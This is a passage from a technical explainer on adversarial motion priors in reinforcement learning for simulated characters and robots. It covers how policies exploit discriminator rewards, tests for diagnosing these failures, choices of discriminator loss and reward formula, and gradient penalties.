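−0.5 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50,

while a character that falls on the first step collects −0.5. Improving the gait doesn't help much. Even if good walking earned −0.1 per step, it would total −10, still far worse than falling at once. With a reward of +0.5 the totals become 50 for surviving and 0.5 for falling, so the policy learns to stay up in any style it can manage.

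The main analysis of this problem predates AMP. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed with a three-state example that a positive reward can make a policy loop even when the discriminator is ideal. The states are a start, a midpoint and a goal that ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from the start to the midpoint to the goal, but the policy returns from the midpoint to the start once before it goes to the goal.

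The ideal discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two datasets. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the policy's, so D = 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but only a quarter of the policy's, so D = 2/3. The step back never appears in the demonstration, so D = 0. Under the reward −log(1 − D), used in GAIL, these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper's own figures use base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The discounted totals are

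- demonstrator: 0.69 + 0.99 · 1.10 = 1.78
- policy with one detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² · 0.69 + 0.99³ · 1.10 = 2.44

The detour has the higher return because it collects the reward for the forward step twice, and the step back isn't penalized. The demonstrator's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the forward step were less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that threshold is about 2% of the goal reward, and here the forward step earns 63%. Training the discriminator on more detours doesn't reduce the reward for the forward step, which still makes up half of the steps in both datasets. The humanoids that Merel and colleagues saw repeatedly getting up and falling over may have been doing something similar, since each repetition passes through motion that looks like the clips.

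Kostrikov and colleagues also measured how well a policy can score with a positive reward and no imitation. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the policy earned 0.69 on every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true score includes a bonus for staying upright, the policy scored around 1,000. This was about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning, although the policy used no demonstrations.

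The same positive reward failed completely on a simulated robot arm, even with 600 demonstrations from people in virtual reality available. The arm had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block against another. Finishing the task also stopped the reward, so the policy could collect more reward by delaying.

Policies can still exploit a reward that can take either sign. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, uses log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above ½ and negative when it is below. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's motion, so most rewards are negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learned to end their episodes early.

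They fix this by also learning a reward for the end of the episode. They add an artificial final state, marked by an extra input to the discriminator, and treat the agent as remaining there forever. The discriminator scores this state highly if the demonstrator's episodes end in the same way, and poorly if only the policy's episodes end. The state's reward r_end adds γ · r_end / (1 − γ) to the value of the last real step. They found that calculating this term directly was much less stable than letting the value function learn it. With the learned final reward, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

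This remedy would be harder to apply to motion clips, because a clip ends when the recording stops, not when the actor falls. Marking the end of every clip as a final state would train the discriminator to treat ending an episode as part of the style. AMP leaves the reward after a fall at zero, the lowest value its style reward can take, which favours survival. This suits walking but also adds to the incentive to shuffle or stand still. Systems whose style reward can be negative need another way to discourage policies from ending episodes early, such as the early termination penalty in WASABI, an imitation method with a Wasserstein loss.

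Training a second policy on a constant reward of +0.5 per step, with the same rules for ending an episode, tests for this cause directly. If it behaves much like the policy trained on the style reward, the discriminator has contributed little. For a policy that falls early, the equivalent test is to add a large penalty for falling and see whether the policy begins to stay up.

### Movements that score highly by accident

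The discriminator's training loss doesn't constrain its scores for movements outside both datasets, so some unnatural movements may score well by chance. Diwan and colleagues found that AMP's scores for a frozen policy's motion varied widely, but they didn't show a policy learning to exploit the high scores.

In ordinary AMP training, this kind of exploit tends to be short-lived. Once the policy starts to produce the movement, the discriminator trains on it as policy motion and scores it lower. Any gain may last only a few rounds, which makes the exploit hard to catch. Few cases are documented, and the clearest come from discriminators that are no longer being trained.

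In the most detailed case, Mu and colleagues trained a policy and a discriminator together with AMP, froze the discriminator, and used it to train new policies from scratch on the same task. The discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policies trained, and the policies often moved unnaturally while scoring well. The falling accuracy points to exploitation, because the discriminator would have kept classifying the policies' motion correctly if the reward had just been low and flat.

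They tested this on 12 walking styles, in a task where the character had to reach a target location. A separate classifier, trained on a dataset of 100 styles, judged whether the character moved in the intended style:

| Average over 12 styles | Normal AMP | Frozen discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized task return | 0.874 | 0.771 |
| Share classified as the intended style | 0.962 | 0.205 |

For the "AeroPlane" style, in which the character spreads its arms like wings, the frozen discriminator gave a slightly higher task return than normal AMP (0.871 against 0.867) but a style accuracy of zero, a failure that the task return alone would not have revealed. Results also varied widely between runs. For the "Chicken" style, the mean accuracy was 0.306 with a standard deviation of 0.530, so some runs probably found the style while others missed it entirely.

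On six single clips, the average pose error rose from 0.046 m to 0.246 m. It rose least for walking (0.028 m to 0.044 m) and most for the cartwheel (0.043 m to 0.419 m). The pose errors alone don't show that the policies exploited the reward, since a frozen discriminator may also cause such errors by giving a new policy no useful reward in the regions where the policy starts.

*ASE* also reuses a frozen discriminator, but its new policy chooses among skills that an earlier policy learned instead of controlling the joints directly. The paper reports that this largely eliminated the exploitation, because the character could no longer produce most of the strange movements. *ASE* also gives the style reward a weight of only 0.1. Its evidence is a visual comparison, in which the frozen discriminator made the motion smoother and less jittery.

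Scoring the same rollouts with several discriminators, trained in runs with different random seeds, can test whether a high score is accidental. Motion that resembles the clips should score well with most of the discriminators, so a movement that scores highly with only one is probably exploiting an error in that network.

### What the robot-arm controls show

A policy may also improve for reasons unrelated to its reward. Zhu and Wang recorded a peak of 42% with random-noise rewards, which suggests this can happen. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original model's 26.2%, because it is the highest of many fluctuating measurements from training rollouts, where the model samples its actions. The 26.2% comes from a separate test in which the model always took its most likely action, and Zhu and Wang never ran that test on the noise-trained model. The random-noise result also doesn't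 show that learned rewards are useless.

Their early attempts to repair the discriminator also had little effect. Weakening its training, with 8 updates per round instead of 100 and softened training labels, left success at about 26%. They then added the true task reward and more discriminator updates, but success still reached only 26.6%.

Results from a comparison method suggest that the policy learning rate was a bottleneck in the early runs. In this method, a stronger teacher model scores each of the student's actions, so the feedback is known to be useful. It still reached only 28.1% at a very low learning rate, compared with 81.6% in the main experiment, where the rate was 25 times higher. The discriminator failed under much the same conditions as the 28.1% run, so the early runs look more like failed learning than exploitation, and perhaps no change to the reward alone would have fixed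 them. The runs weren't matched in length or other settings, and they cover one task without repeated seeds, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

### A test procedure

The causes often leave different patterns in the style reward and the episode length, but some look alike until a further test separates them.

| Cause | Style reward per step | Episode length | Test that helps to identify it |
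|---|---|---|---|
| Safe local optimum | Modest, no longer rising | Near the maximum | The motion appears from other starting poses |
| Easy subset of clips | High | Near the maximum | Rollouts match only a few clips |
| Always-positive reward | Any positive value | Near the maximum | A constant reward gives similar behaviour |
| Always-negative reward | Negative | Short | A penalty for falling lengthens episodes |
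| Accidental high score | High | Any | Other discriminators give low scores |
| Failed learning | Low and flat | Any | A reward known to work fails too, or succeeds where this one didn't |

A full check of a trained policy might go as follows:

1. Measure things that the reward did not use. For a single clip, the time-warped pose error is a good start, but it ignores differences in speed and measures joint positions only relative to the pelvis. A character walking on the spot at half speed could therefore score well. Ground speed and joint range cover these gaps. Zou and colleagues took the middle 90% of each leg joint's movement in every one-second window and divided it by the range in the clip. For a dataset with several styles, an independent classifier like the one used by Mu and colleagues can check the style. Task return is no substitute: in *ASE*, policies trained without motion data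 scored 0.67 on reaching a location, against 0.45 for the full method, partly by flinging themselves towards the target.

2. Train a fresh discriminator on clips that played no part in training the policy. Use some of these clips and some of the policy's rollouts for training, and keep the rest for testing. High accuracy on its own proves little, because a new discriminator can often separate even good motion from the data. Repeat the test with rollouts from a tracking policy on the same body. If the discriminator separates those just as easily, it is probably picking up differences between simulation and motion capture. If it struggles with the tracked motion but easily recognizes the AMP policy's, the AMP policy has a fault of its own.

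3. Train control policies on a constant reward and on random rewards with the same average and spread as the real style reward. Keep the starting poses, the rules for ending an episode and the training budget the same. Compare the policies at a checkpoint chosen in advance, not at their peaks, and use several seeds. The constant reward shows how much survival alone can achieve. The random reward shows how far the policy can drift by luck.

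4. Plot episode length beside the average style reward per step. The total reward mixes the two. A policy that walks well for 100 steps at 0.8 collects 80 before discounting, while one that stands awkwardly for 500 steps at 0.2 collects 100.

5. Count how many clips the rollouts cover, with the distance to each match, and compare the result with each clip's share of the dataset. For a policy that follows commands, also sweep the commands over their full range.

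6. Watch complete rollouts chosen at random before anyone has seen the results. Summary numbers can miss what happens late in an episode. In one of Zhu and Wang's test episodes, the arm put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. Their best policy had the object on the plate at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but only 58.6% ended with it there.

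## Choosing the discriminator's loss and the reward formula

A motion prior needs a loss to train the discriminator and a reward formula to turn the discriminator's output into the policy's reward. In AMP, Peng and colleagues used a least-squares loss and a clipped quadratic reward. Much of the public code called AMP uses the older cross-entropy loss and GAIL's logarithmic reward. In the ideal case both losses give the discriminator the same information, so switching losses can't fix perfect separation. The loss can still affect how training reaches that point, and the reward formula determines how much of the information reaches the policy.

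### Three losses

The cross-entropy loss comes from the original GAN. The network outputs a logit ℓ, and the sigmoid function turns it into D = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), the estimated probability that a transition came from the clips. Training minimizes

L_CE = −E_ref[log D] − E_pol[log(1 − D)],

where E_ref is the average over reference transitions and E_pol the average over the policy's transitions. A reference transition with D = 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the loss, and one with D = 0.1 contributes 2.30.

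The least-squares loss has no sigmoid. The network outputs a score f, which can be any number, and training is a regression towards 1 on the clips and −1 on the policy's motion:

L_LS = E_ref[(f − 1)²] + E_pol[(f + 1)²].

(Peng and colleagues write this score as D too, although it isn't a probability.)

The hinge loss, which is common in image GANs, also uses an unbounded score. It stops counting a transition once its score has passed the target:

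L_hinge = E_ref[max(0, 1 − f)] + E_pol[max(0, 1 + f)].

A reference transition that scores 1.7 has a hinge loss of zero but a least-squares loss of 0.49, because least squares penalizes scores above the target of 1 as well as those below it.

### The ideal discriminator under each loss

Suppose the discriminator could take any value at each transition, independently of its values elsewhere. The best value at a given transition then depends only on how common that transition is in the two datasets. Let p_ref be its density in the reference data and p_pol its density in the policy's motion. Its contribution to the cross-entropy loss is

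−p_ref log D − p_pol log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_ref/D = p_pol/(1 − D), so

D* = p_ref / (p_ref + p_pol).

For least squares, the contribution is p_ref(f − 1)² + p_pol(f + 1)². Its derivative is zero when p_ref(f − 1) + p_pol(f + 1) = 0, so

f* = (p_ref − p_pol) / (p_ref + p_pol) = 2D* − 1.

The two outputs are the same quantity on different scales, related by f* = 2D* − 1. If a transition is ten times rarer in the clips than in the policy's motion, D* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and f* is −9/11, or about −0.82.

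If the datasets don't overlap, p_ref is zero everywhere the policy goes. D* is then 0 and f* is −1, whether the policy walks decently or falls. The perfect-discriminator theorems of Arjovsky and Bottou rest on assumptions about the data, not the loss, so they also apply to least squares.

The hinge loss keeps even less information. For scores between −1 and 1, the contribution is p_ref(1 − f) + p_pol(1 + f), which is linear in f with slope p_pol − p_ref. The minimum is therefore at an endpoint, with f* = 1 where the clips are denser and f* = −1 where the policy's motion is denser. A transition slightly rarer in the clips than in the rollouts gets the same −1 as one a hundred times rarer. A real network can't jump between the two values at every boundary, so in practice it will also give intermediate scores. These come from the smoothness of the network rather than from the loss, so hinge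 scores are a doubtful basis for a reward.

Peng and colleagues also cite a proof from the original least-squares GAN paper that the least-squares objective minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence between the two distributions. The proof doesn't carry over directly to AMP because, with labels of 1 and −1, it assumes that the generator moves the discriminator's scores for its samples towards 0, whereas AMP's reward is highest at a score of 1.

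### AMP's vanishing-gradient argument

Peng and colleagues chose a least-squares loss because the gradients of the cross-entropy loss tend to vanish as the sigmoid saturates, which they say can hamper policy training. They add that least squares had given more stable training and better results in image synthesis.

The vanishing-gradient argument holds for an image generator trained on the original GAN loss. The generator's gradient includes, as a factor, the derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to the logit, which is −D. At a logit of −8, this factor is about −0.0003, which shrinks the whole gradient.

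AMP's policy, however, gets only reward values from the discriminator, so no gradient passes from the discriminator to the policy that could vanish. For example, the code of Rofunc, an open-source robot-learning package, turns off gradient tracking while it computes the style reward.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because differences in reward can also vanish. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), equals log(1 + e^ℓ), and its slope with respect to the logit ℓ is D, the same small factor as before. Raising a transition's logit from −8 to −7 increases its reward by only 0.0006.

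The loss affects whether logits get that low. Suppose the discriminator's logit is kg, where the feature g is 1 on every clip and −1 on all the policy's motion, and further training changes only k. The cross-entropy loss is then 2 log(1 + e^(−k)), which is 0.25 at k = 2, 0.013 at k = 5 and 0.00009 at k = 10. It keeps falling as k grows, so continued training keeps moving the logits apart. The least-squares loss is 2(k − 1)², which is lowest at k = 1, where the logits are 1 and −1.

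Now suppose the policy produces a slightly better movement, with g = −0.8:

| | Output before | Output after | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, k = 1, AMP reward | −1 | −0.8 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy, k = 10, GAIL reward | −10 | −8 | 0.0003 |
| Cross-entropy, k = 2, GAIL reward | −2 | −1.6 | 0.057 |

Both discriminators separate the existing data perfectly, but with least squares the improvement is large enough for the policy to learn from. This is probably the strongest argument for AMP's choice of least squares. The argument assumes that the network's output rises gradually between the two datasets, which neither loss guarantees.

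The last row shows that the advantage shrinks if something else keeps the logits small, such as weight decay (which penalizes large network weights) or a gradient penalty.

PPO may also compensate for tiny differences in style reward, because implementations usually divide each action's advantage (how much better it did than the expected return) by the standard deviation of the advantages in the batch. This scales the differences back up, along with any errors in the value function, unless a more variable task reward dominates the standard deviation.

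Least squares also changes which transitions most influence the discriminator. Suppose a new, unnatural movement happens to score 3. The slope of the least-squares loss is 2(3 + 1) = 8, while the slope of the cross-entropy loss at a logit of 3 is 0.95 and can never exceed 1. A least-squares discriminator should therefore correct accidental high scores more forcefully. A glitch in the motion capture that scores far below 1 also influences it more. Both effects follow from the formulas, but how much they matter in a full training run has to be tested.

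In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu and colleagues say that the least-squares loss and the quadratic reward give smoother gradients that don't saturate, and that they improve convergence towards the reference motion. Their experiments don't test this, because the relevant ablation removed the motion prior instead of changing its loss. However, the reward does saturate, since it is 0 whenever the discriminator's score is −1 or lower.

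### Three reward formulas

The formulas in common use are

- GAIL: r = −log(1 − D)
- logit: r = ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), the reward used in AIRL
- AMP: r = max[0, 1 − 0.25(f − 1)²]

With an ideal discriminator, each reward is a function of the density ratio ρ = p_ref/p_pol between the reference data and the policy. GAIL's reward is log(1 + ρ), the logit reward is log ρ, and AMP's reward is 1 − 1/(1 + ρ)².

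| Density ratio p_ref/p_pol | GAIL | AMP | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.398 | 0.992 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.174 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | −4.61 |

A ratio of 1 means that the policy produces the transition as often as the clips do, so the ratio is 1 everywhere once imitation is perfect. Ratios far below 1 are typical early in training.

For poor motion, where ρ is small, AMP's reward is about twice GAIL's, because AMP's 1 − 1/(1 + ρ)² is approximately 2ρ and GAIL's log(1 + ρ) is approximately ρ. A constant factor of two makes little difference to a policy trained on style alone, so the two formulas give almost the same signal in the region where saturation occurs. When ρ is large, GAIL's reward keeps growing logarithmically, while AMP's levels off at 1.

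Both formulas reward early progress only slightly. Improving a transition's ratio from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.085 to GAIL's reward and 0.154 to AMP's, while improving it from 0.1 to 1 adds about 0.6 to each. The logit increases by 2.30 in both cases. If the discriminator's ranking of bad movements is meaningful, using the logit as the reward gives the policy a much clearer signal of that ranking.

The drawback is that the logit has no lower limit. If the datasets don't overlap, the ideal logit is minus infinity on all of the policy's motion, so a real network's values there can vary just as arbitrarily as the log D rewards that Diwan and colleagues described. The logit can also be positive or negative, so it can reward ending an episode early, as happened with AIRL.

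Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that if all episodes have the same length, each reward formula corresponds to minimizing a different divergence between the policy's distribution and the reference distribution. The logit corresponds to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the average of log(p_ref/p_pol) over the policy's own transitions is minus the divergence from the policy's distribution to the reference distribution. This divergence is infinite if the policy visits a region that the reference data never covers, whereas GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most log 2. The choice of formula therefore partly determines whether the signal becomes extreme or goes flat when the distributions separate.

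### What clipping gains and loses

A bounded reward limits returns. With a discount factor of 0.99, a style reward between 0 and 1 adds up to at most 100, whatever the discriminator outputs. The value function, which has to predict these returns, is easier to fit when no single transition can move its targets far. If the reward were the raw logit, one transition scored at −10 would cancel the maximum task reward from ten steps.

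The bound also makes it easier to weight the two rewards. In AMP, equal weights have a clear meaning when the task reward also lies between 0 and 1, because the style reward then has the same range. Peng and colleagues say only that they shift, scale and clip the style reward to keep it between 0 and 1, as was common in earlier reinforcement learning systems.

The quadratic formula, more than the clip, keeps the reward bounded. An ideal least-squares score lies between −1 and 1, and the formula maps those scores to values between 0 and 1. The clip can take effect only when the network outputs a score outside the −1 to 1 range.

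Overshooting is common because regression toward −1 scatters scores on both sides of it. Scores of −0.95, −1.00, −1.05 and −1.40 become rewards of 0.049, 0, 0 and 0. It is unclear how much useful information this discards. The least-squares loss penalizes −1.40 as an error instead of counting it as a stronger rejection than −1.00, so the order of scores below −1 may mean nothing. But a partly trained network may also extrapolate sensibly and give lower scores to movements further from the reference motions. If it scores a stumble at −1.05 and a flailing body at −1.40, clipping the reward at 0 removes a difference that could have helped the policy when it had little else to learn from.

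The formula lowers the reward for scores above 1. The reward is 0.94 at a score of 1.5, 0.75 at 2 (the same as at 0), and 0 at 3. This stops the policy from gaining by seeking extreme scores. The protection against exploitation is limited, because an unnatural movement that scores 1 still receives the full reward.

A large or erratic task reward can also disrupt training, even when the style reward is bounded. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, where they trained a humanoid to find a ball and kick it into a goal. The reward for scoring was rare and large. When one value function predicted the sum of all rewards, its estimates were noisy and learning suffered. The imbalance between rewards grew later in training as the task reward increased. They instead trained one value function for goal-related rewards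 and another for style and regularization, and normalized the advantages from each before combining them.

*MESSI* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a system for training animated soccer players, uses a similar method. Each objective has its own value estimate and its own normalized advantages, so the balance between task and style depends much more on the chosen weights than on the range of the style reward. For most skills, the two weights are equal. Another option is to normalize the style reward itself, which is done mainly with Wasserstein critics because their scores have no fixed scale.

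### Caps inside the logarithm

GAIL's reward has no upper limit. As D approaches 1, −log(1 − D) goes to infinity, and on a computer D can round to exactly 1. Implementations usually prevent this with a cap inside the logarithm. The style reward in *MESSI* is

r = −log max(1 − D, 10⁻⁴),

which cannot exceed −log 10⁻⁴ = 9.21.

The cap takes effect only when D is above 0.9999. An ideal discriminator outputs a value that high only for transitions at least about 10,000 times as common in the clips as in the policy's motion. Saturation happens at the other end of the range, where D is close to 0 and the reward is close to its minimum, so the cap does not affect it.

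The cap is also much looser than AMP's. Under the capped logarithm, the maximum reward is 13 times the reward for a transition from a policy that matches the clips perfectly (9.21 against 0.693). Under AMP's formula, it is only a third higher (1 against 0.75). A policy that finds a movement with an accidentally high score can therefore gain far more under the logarithmic reward, at least until the discriminator learns to score that movement lower. The largest possible discounted return is 921 instead of 100, so the cap also stabilizes the value function less.

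### The loss in public implementations

Many people who train a policy with "AMP" use a different loss from the one Peng and colleagues described. For example, *Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP)*, a documentation page for the open-source reinforcement learning library skrl, describes a discriminator trained with cross-entropy, with labels of 1 for reference transitions and 0 for the policy's. The reward is the capped logarithm with the same constant of 10⁻⁴, multiplied by 2 by default, so its maximum is 18.4. The default weights are 0 for the task reward and 1 for the style reward.

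The factor of 2 brings the logarithmic reward close to AMP's for poor motion. At a density ratio of 0.1, the logarithmic reward is 0.19 and AMP's is 0.17, and at 0.01 both are 0.02. The documentation doesn't give this as the reason for the factor. skrl's developers adapted their code, including the reward formula, from NVIDIA's IsaacGymEnvs, a collection of simulated training environments.

*MESSI* builds on the motion-imitation framework MimicKit, and its reward has the same form and constant. In an appendix, *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original AMP objective as cross-entropy with the reward −log(1 − D). The version found in code has therefore begun to replace the published one in the literature.

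The least-squares version is still in use. Besides *Hiking in the Wild*, *T-GMP* (2026) uses it for a humanoid, with a discriminator that also receives terrain features. "AMP baselines" in different papers may therefore have different losses and rewards, and results from one version may not hold for the other. For instance, Diwan and colleagues used cross-entropy when they kept training AMP's discriminator against a frozen policy, so their results may not apply to the least-squares version.

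Anyone who changes the discriminator's loss also has to change the reward formula. Suppose the discriminator is trained with cross-entropy, but its logit is fed into AMP's quadratic formula. A logit of 1, which means a 73% probability that the motion came from the clips, earns the full reward of 1. A logit of 3, which means 95%, earns 0, the same as a logit of −1. The policy would therefore lose reward as its motion became more like the clips beyond a logit of 1. Rofunc's code avoids this by switching the loss and the reward together with a single setting.

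### Evidence from comparisons

Peng and colleagues tested their system without the gradient penalty and without velocity features. They don't report testing it without the least-squares loss or the clipped reward, so the full system's good results can't be attributed to either.

Rofunc's documentation comes closest to the missing test. It compares the two losses, each with its matching reward, on a simulated humanoid learning to dance and to walk. The developers conclude that least squares is a stable trick but "seems not necessary". This is useful practical experience but weak evidence, because it covers only two motions and the accompanying text gives no number of seeds or measure of motion quality. The code can also apply a gradient penalty and weight decay with either loss. If these were active, they would have kept the logits from growing, which is the main problem that least squares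 might otherwise have prevented. The result would then show only that least squares adds little to a discriminator that is already well regularized.

There is much more data on reward formulas, though not from AMP. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents by adversarial imitation on ten tasks. Five tasks used simulated walkers and runners, and the others used a robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail or turn a pen. They varied dozens of settings at random and compared the reward formulas by how well each did when the other settings were good. This guards against a formula winning only because the rest of the system was tuned for it.

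The best reward formula depended on who provided the demonstrations. With demonstrations from another trained agent, the logit did best, provided that the system also learned a value for the end of an episode, as Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed. With human demonstrations, GAIL's −log(1 − D) did best. The second finding seems more relevant to motion capture, but it comes from only two tasks, the door and the hammer. People demonstrated both by operating the same simulated hand that the agent controlled, so the motions didn't have to be retargeted from a different body.

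A fourth formula, FAIRL, did much worse than the rest. Its reward is −ℓe^ℓ, which for an ideal discriminator is 0 at a density ratio of 1, −23 at a ratio of 10 and −461 at a ratio of 100. Orsini and colleagues suspect that these extreme values caused the failure, because clipping large rewards helped FAIRL significantly. Clipping helped GAIL's reward slightly and didn't help the logit or log D. Most of FAIRL's deficit came from algorithms that learn from stored experience. AMP uses PPO, which doesn't, so FAIRL might do less badly there.

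These results suggest that clipping matters most when a formula can produce extreme values, and that it isn't a general fix for instability. They don't show whether AMP should clip. The agents had no separate task reward, so the experiments couldn't show whether a bounded reward is easier to balance against one. The scores also measured success at the task, not the quality of the movement, so a formula that led to ugly but effective motion would have ranked well.

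Orsini and colleagues also found that the reward formula often had a much smaller effect than whether, and how, the system rescaled each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Depending on the task, rescaling could greatly improve or greatly reduce performance, and so could the choice between fixed statistics from the demonstrations and running statistics from the policy's own data. If two AMP losses are compared with differently scaled discriminator inputs, any difference in results may therefore come more from the scaling than from the losses.

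## How the gradient penalty works

Neither the loss nor the reward formula stops the discriminator from changing its score sharply between two almost identical movements. AMP discourages this with a gradient penalty, which it adds to the discriminator's least-squares loss:

L = E_ref[(f − 1)²] + E_pol[(f + 1)²] + (w/2) · E_ref[‖∇f(φ)‖²], with w = 10.

Here φ is the input to the discriminator (the motion features of both states in a transition) and f(φ) is the discriminator's score. The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Its length ‖∇f‖ is the slope of the score in the steepest direction. Peng and colleagues take the gradient with respect to these features, not the character's full state, and only at reference transitions.

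### Computing the penalty

An ordinary training step differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate twice:

1. Run a batch of reference transitions through the discriminator to get their scores.
2. Backpropagate from each score to the input features. This gives one gradient vector per transition and leaves the weights unchanged.
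3. Square the entries of each vector, add them up, average over the batch and multiply by w/2 = 5.
4. Add the result to the classification loss.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, and update them.

The second differentiation happens in step 5. It requires the software to record the operations of step 2 as well as step 1, which takes extra memory and time.

A network with one input and two weights shows the effect. Let f = v · max(0, ux), with u = 3, v = 2 and a positive x. The slope is uv = 6, so the penalty is 5 · 6² = 180. In terms of the weights, the penalty is 5u²v². Its derivatives are 10uv² = 120 for u and 10u²v = 180 for v, so gradient descent shrinks both weights. If x were negative, the unit's output and slope would be zero, and the penalty would not change either weight. The gradient penalty therefore has no effect on a unit that is inactive at every reference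 transition. This is its main difference from weight decay, which shrinks weights regardless of the data.

Step 2 usually differentiates the sum of all the scores, which works only if each score depends on its own input alone. Batch normalization breaks this condition because it rescales each activation using statistics of the whole batch. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) therefore omits it from the penalized network and recommends layer normalization instead.

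### Target slopes and locations

Gradient penalties differ mainly in their target slope and in where they measure the slope. AMP's penalty has the same form as R1. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proposed R1, which applies at real samples, together with R2, which applies at generated samples. Both have a target slope of zero. Once the generated data match the real data, no direction leads to anything more realistic, so the ideal score is flat.

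Gulrajani and colleagues aim for a slope of 1 instead. They designed their penalty for a Wasserstein critic, which ideally has slope 1 along straight lines between suitably matched real and generated samples. Their method, WGAN-GP, measures the slope at εx + (1 − ε)y, where x is a real sample, y is a generated sample and ε is a random number between 0 and 1. However, it pairs the samples at random, and Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017) object in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* that the theory covers only the matched pairs.

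A one-sided version penalizes only slopes above 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reports that this version is less sensitive to the penalty's weight. Gulrajani and colleagues found the two-sided version slightly better in early tests but didn't study the difference fully.

In DRAGAN, Kodali and colleagues measure the discriminator's slope around the real data, at samples with random noise added. They began with a target of zero, but found that too strong a penalty could then make the discriminator give a real sample and its noisy copy the same score. They next tolerated slopes up to a threshold, and finally settled on a target of 1. They warn that a target of 1 makes sense only if the noisy copy no longer looks real. Motion features usually meet that condition, because adding independent noise to the joint rotations and hand positions produces features that describe an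 impossible body. The amount of noise needs more care, because their usual variance of about 10 was meant for images. On features scaled to a variance of 1, it would typically move every feature by about three standard deviations.

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) penalizes the discriminator's gradient norm toward a target of zero at points along a path between a real and a generated sample.

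| Penalty | Target slope | Where it applies | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (AMP) | 0 | Reference samples | (w/2) · E[‖∇f‖²] |
| R2 | 0 | Policy samples | (w/2) · E[‖∇f‖²] |
| WGAN-GP | 1 | Lines between the two | λ · E[(‖∇f‖ − 1)²] |
| One-sided | At most 1 | Usually the same lines | λ · E[max(0, ‖∇f‖ − 1)²] |
| DRAGAN | 1 | Reference samples plus noise | λ · E[(‖∇f‖ − 1)²] |
| Zero-centred path penalty | 0 | Paths between the two | λ · E[‖∇f‖²] |

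AMP and WGAN-GP both use a coefficient of 10, but only AMP halves it. Where the penalty is applied may matter less than the variety of choices suggests. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) tested five choices of location for a zero-centred penalty on a Wasserstein critic and argues that any choice meeting its assumptions gives results similar to established penalties.

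### A GAN with one parameter on each side

Mescheder and colleagues explain the case for a target of zero with a GAN small enough to solve by hand. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator's score is ψx, a straight line with slope ψ. (The signs here follow the convention that real data should score high.)

The generator raises its own score, ψθ, by moving θ in the direction of ψ. The discriminator lowers the same score by moving ψ in the direction of −θ. Because the slope is ψ everywhere, a zero-centred penalty is (g/2)ψ² wherever it applies, and it adds −gψ to the discriminator's update. Near the solution, θ = ψ = 0, training with very small steps follows

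dθ/dt = aψ
dψ/dt = −aθ − gψ.

The constant a depends on the loss. It is ½ for the original GAN and 1 for a Wasserstein loss. To solve the equations, let both parameters change in proportion to e^(λt). The first equation becomes λθ = aψ, so ψ = λθ/a. Substituting this into the second gives λ² + gλ + a² = 0, and therefore

λ = −g/2 ± √(g²/4 − a²).

The real part of λ says how fast the parameters grow or decay, and the imaginary part how fast they rotate around the solution.

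Without a penalty, λ = ±ai, so the parameters circle the equilibrium without approaching it. With a = 1 and a start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the solution is θ = cos t and ψ = −sin t. The generator reaches the correct answer, θ = 0, just when the discriminator's slope is steepest, so it overshoots. Real training takes finite steps, which can move the parameters further away. If both players update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% at every step.

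With g = a = 1, λ is −0.5 ± 0.87i. The parameters still circle the solution, but their distance from it shrinks by more than 97% with each turn. At g = 2 the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows convergence. At g = 10 the two values of λ are −0.10 and −9.90, and the slower component decays at a tenth of the rate at g = 2.

A one-centred penalty pushes ψ towards 1 or −1 even when the generator is exactly right, and that slope pushes the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP didn't converge on this example. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation for its failure in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*.

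For larger GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that either R1 or R2 is enough for convergence, even when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. But the proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that training starts close to the solution, and that learning rates are small. A robot may be unable to reproduce a human clip exactly, and an untrained policy is far from the solution. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the early part of an AMP run, when saturation is most likely.

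### The cliff that the penalty permits

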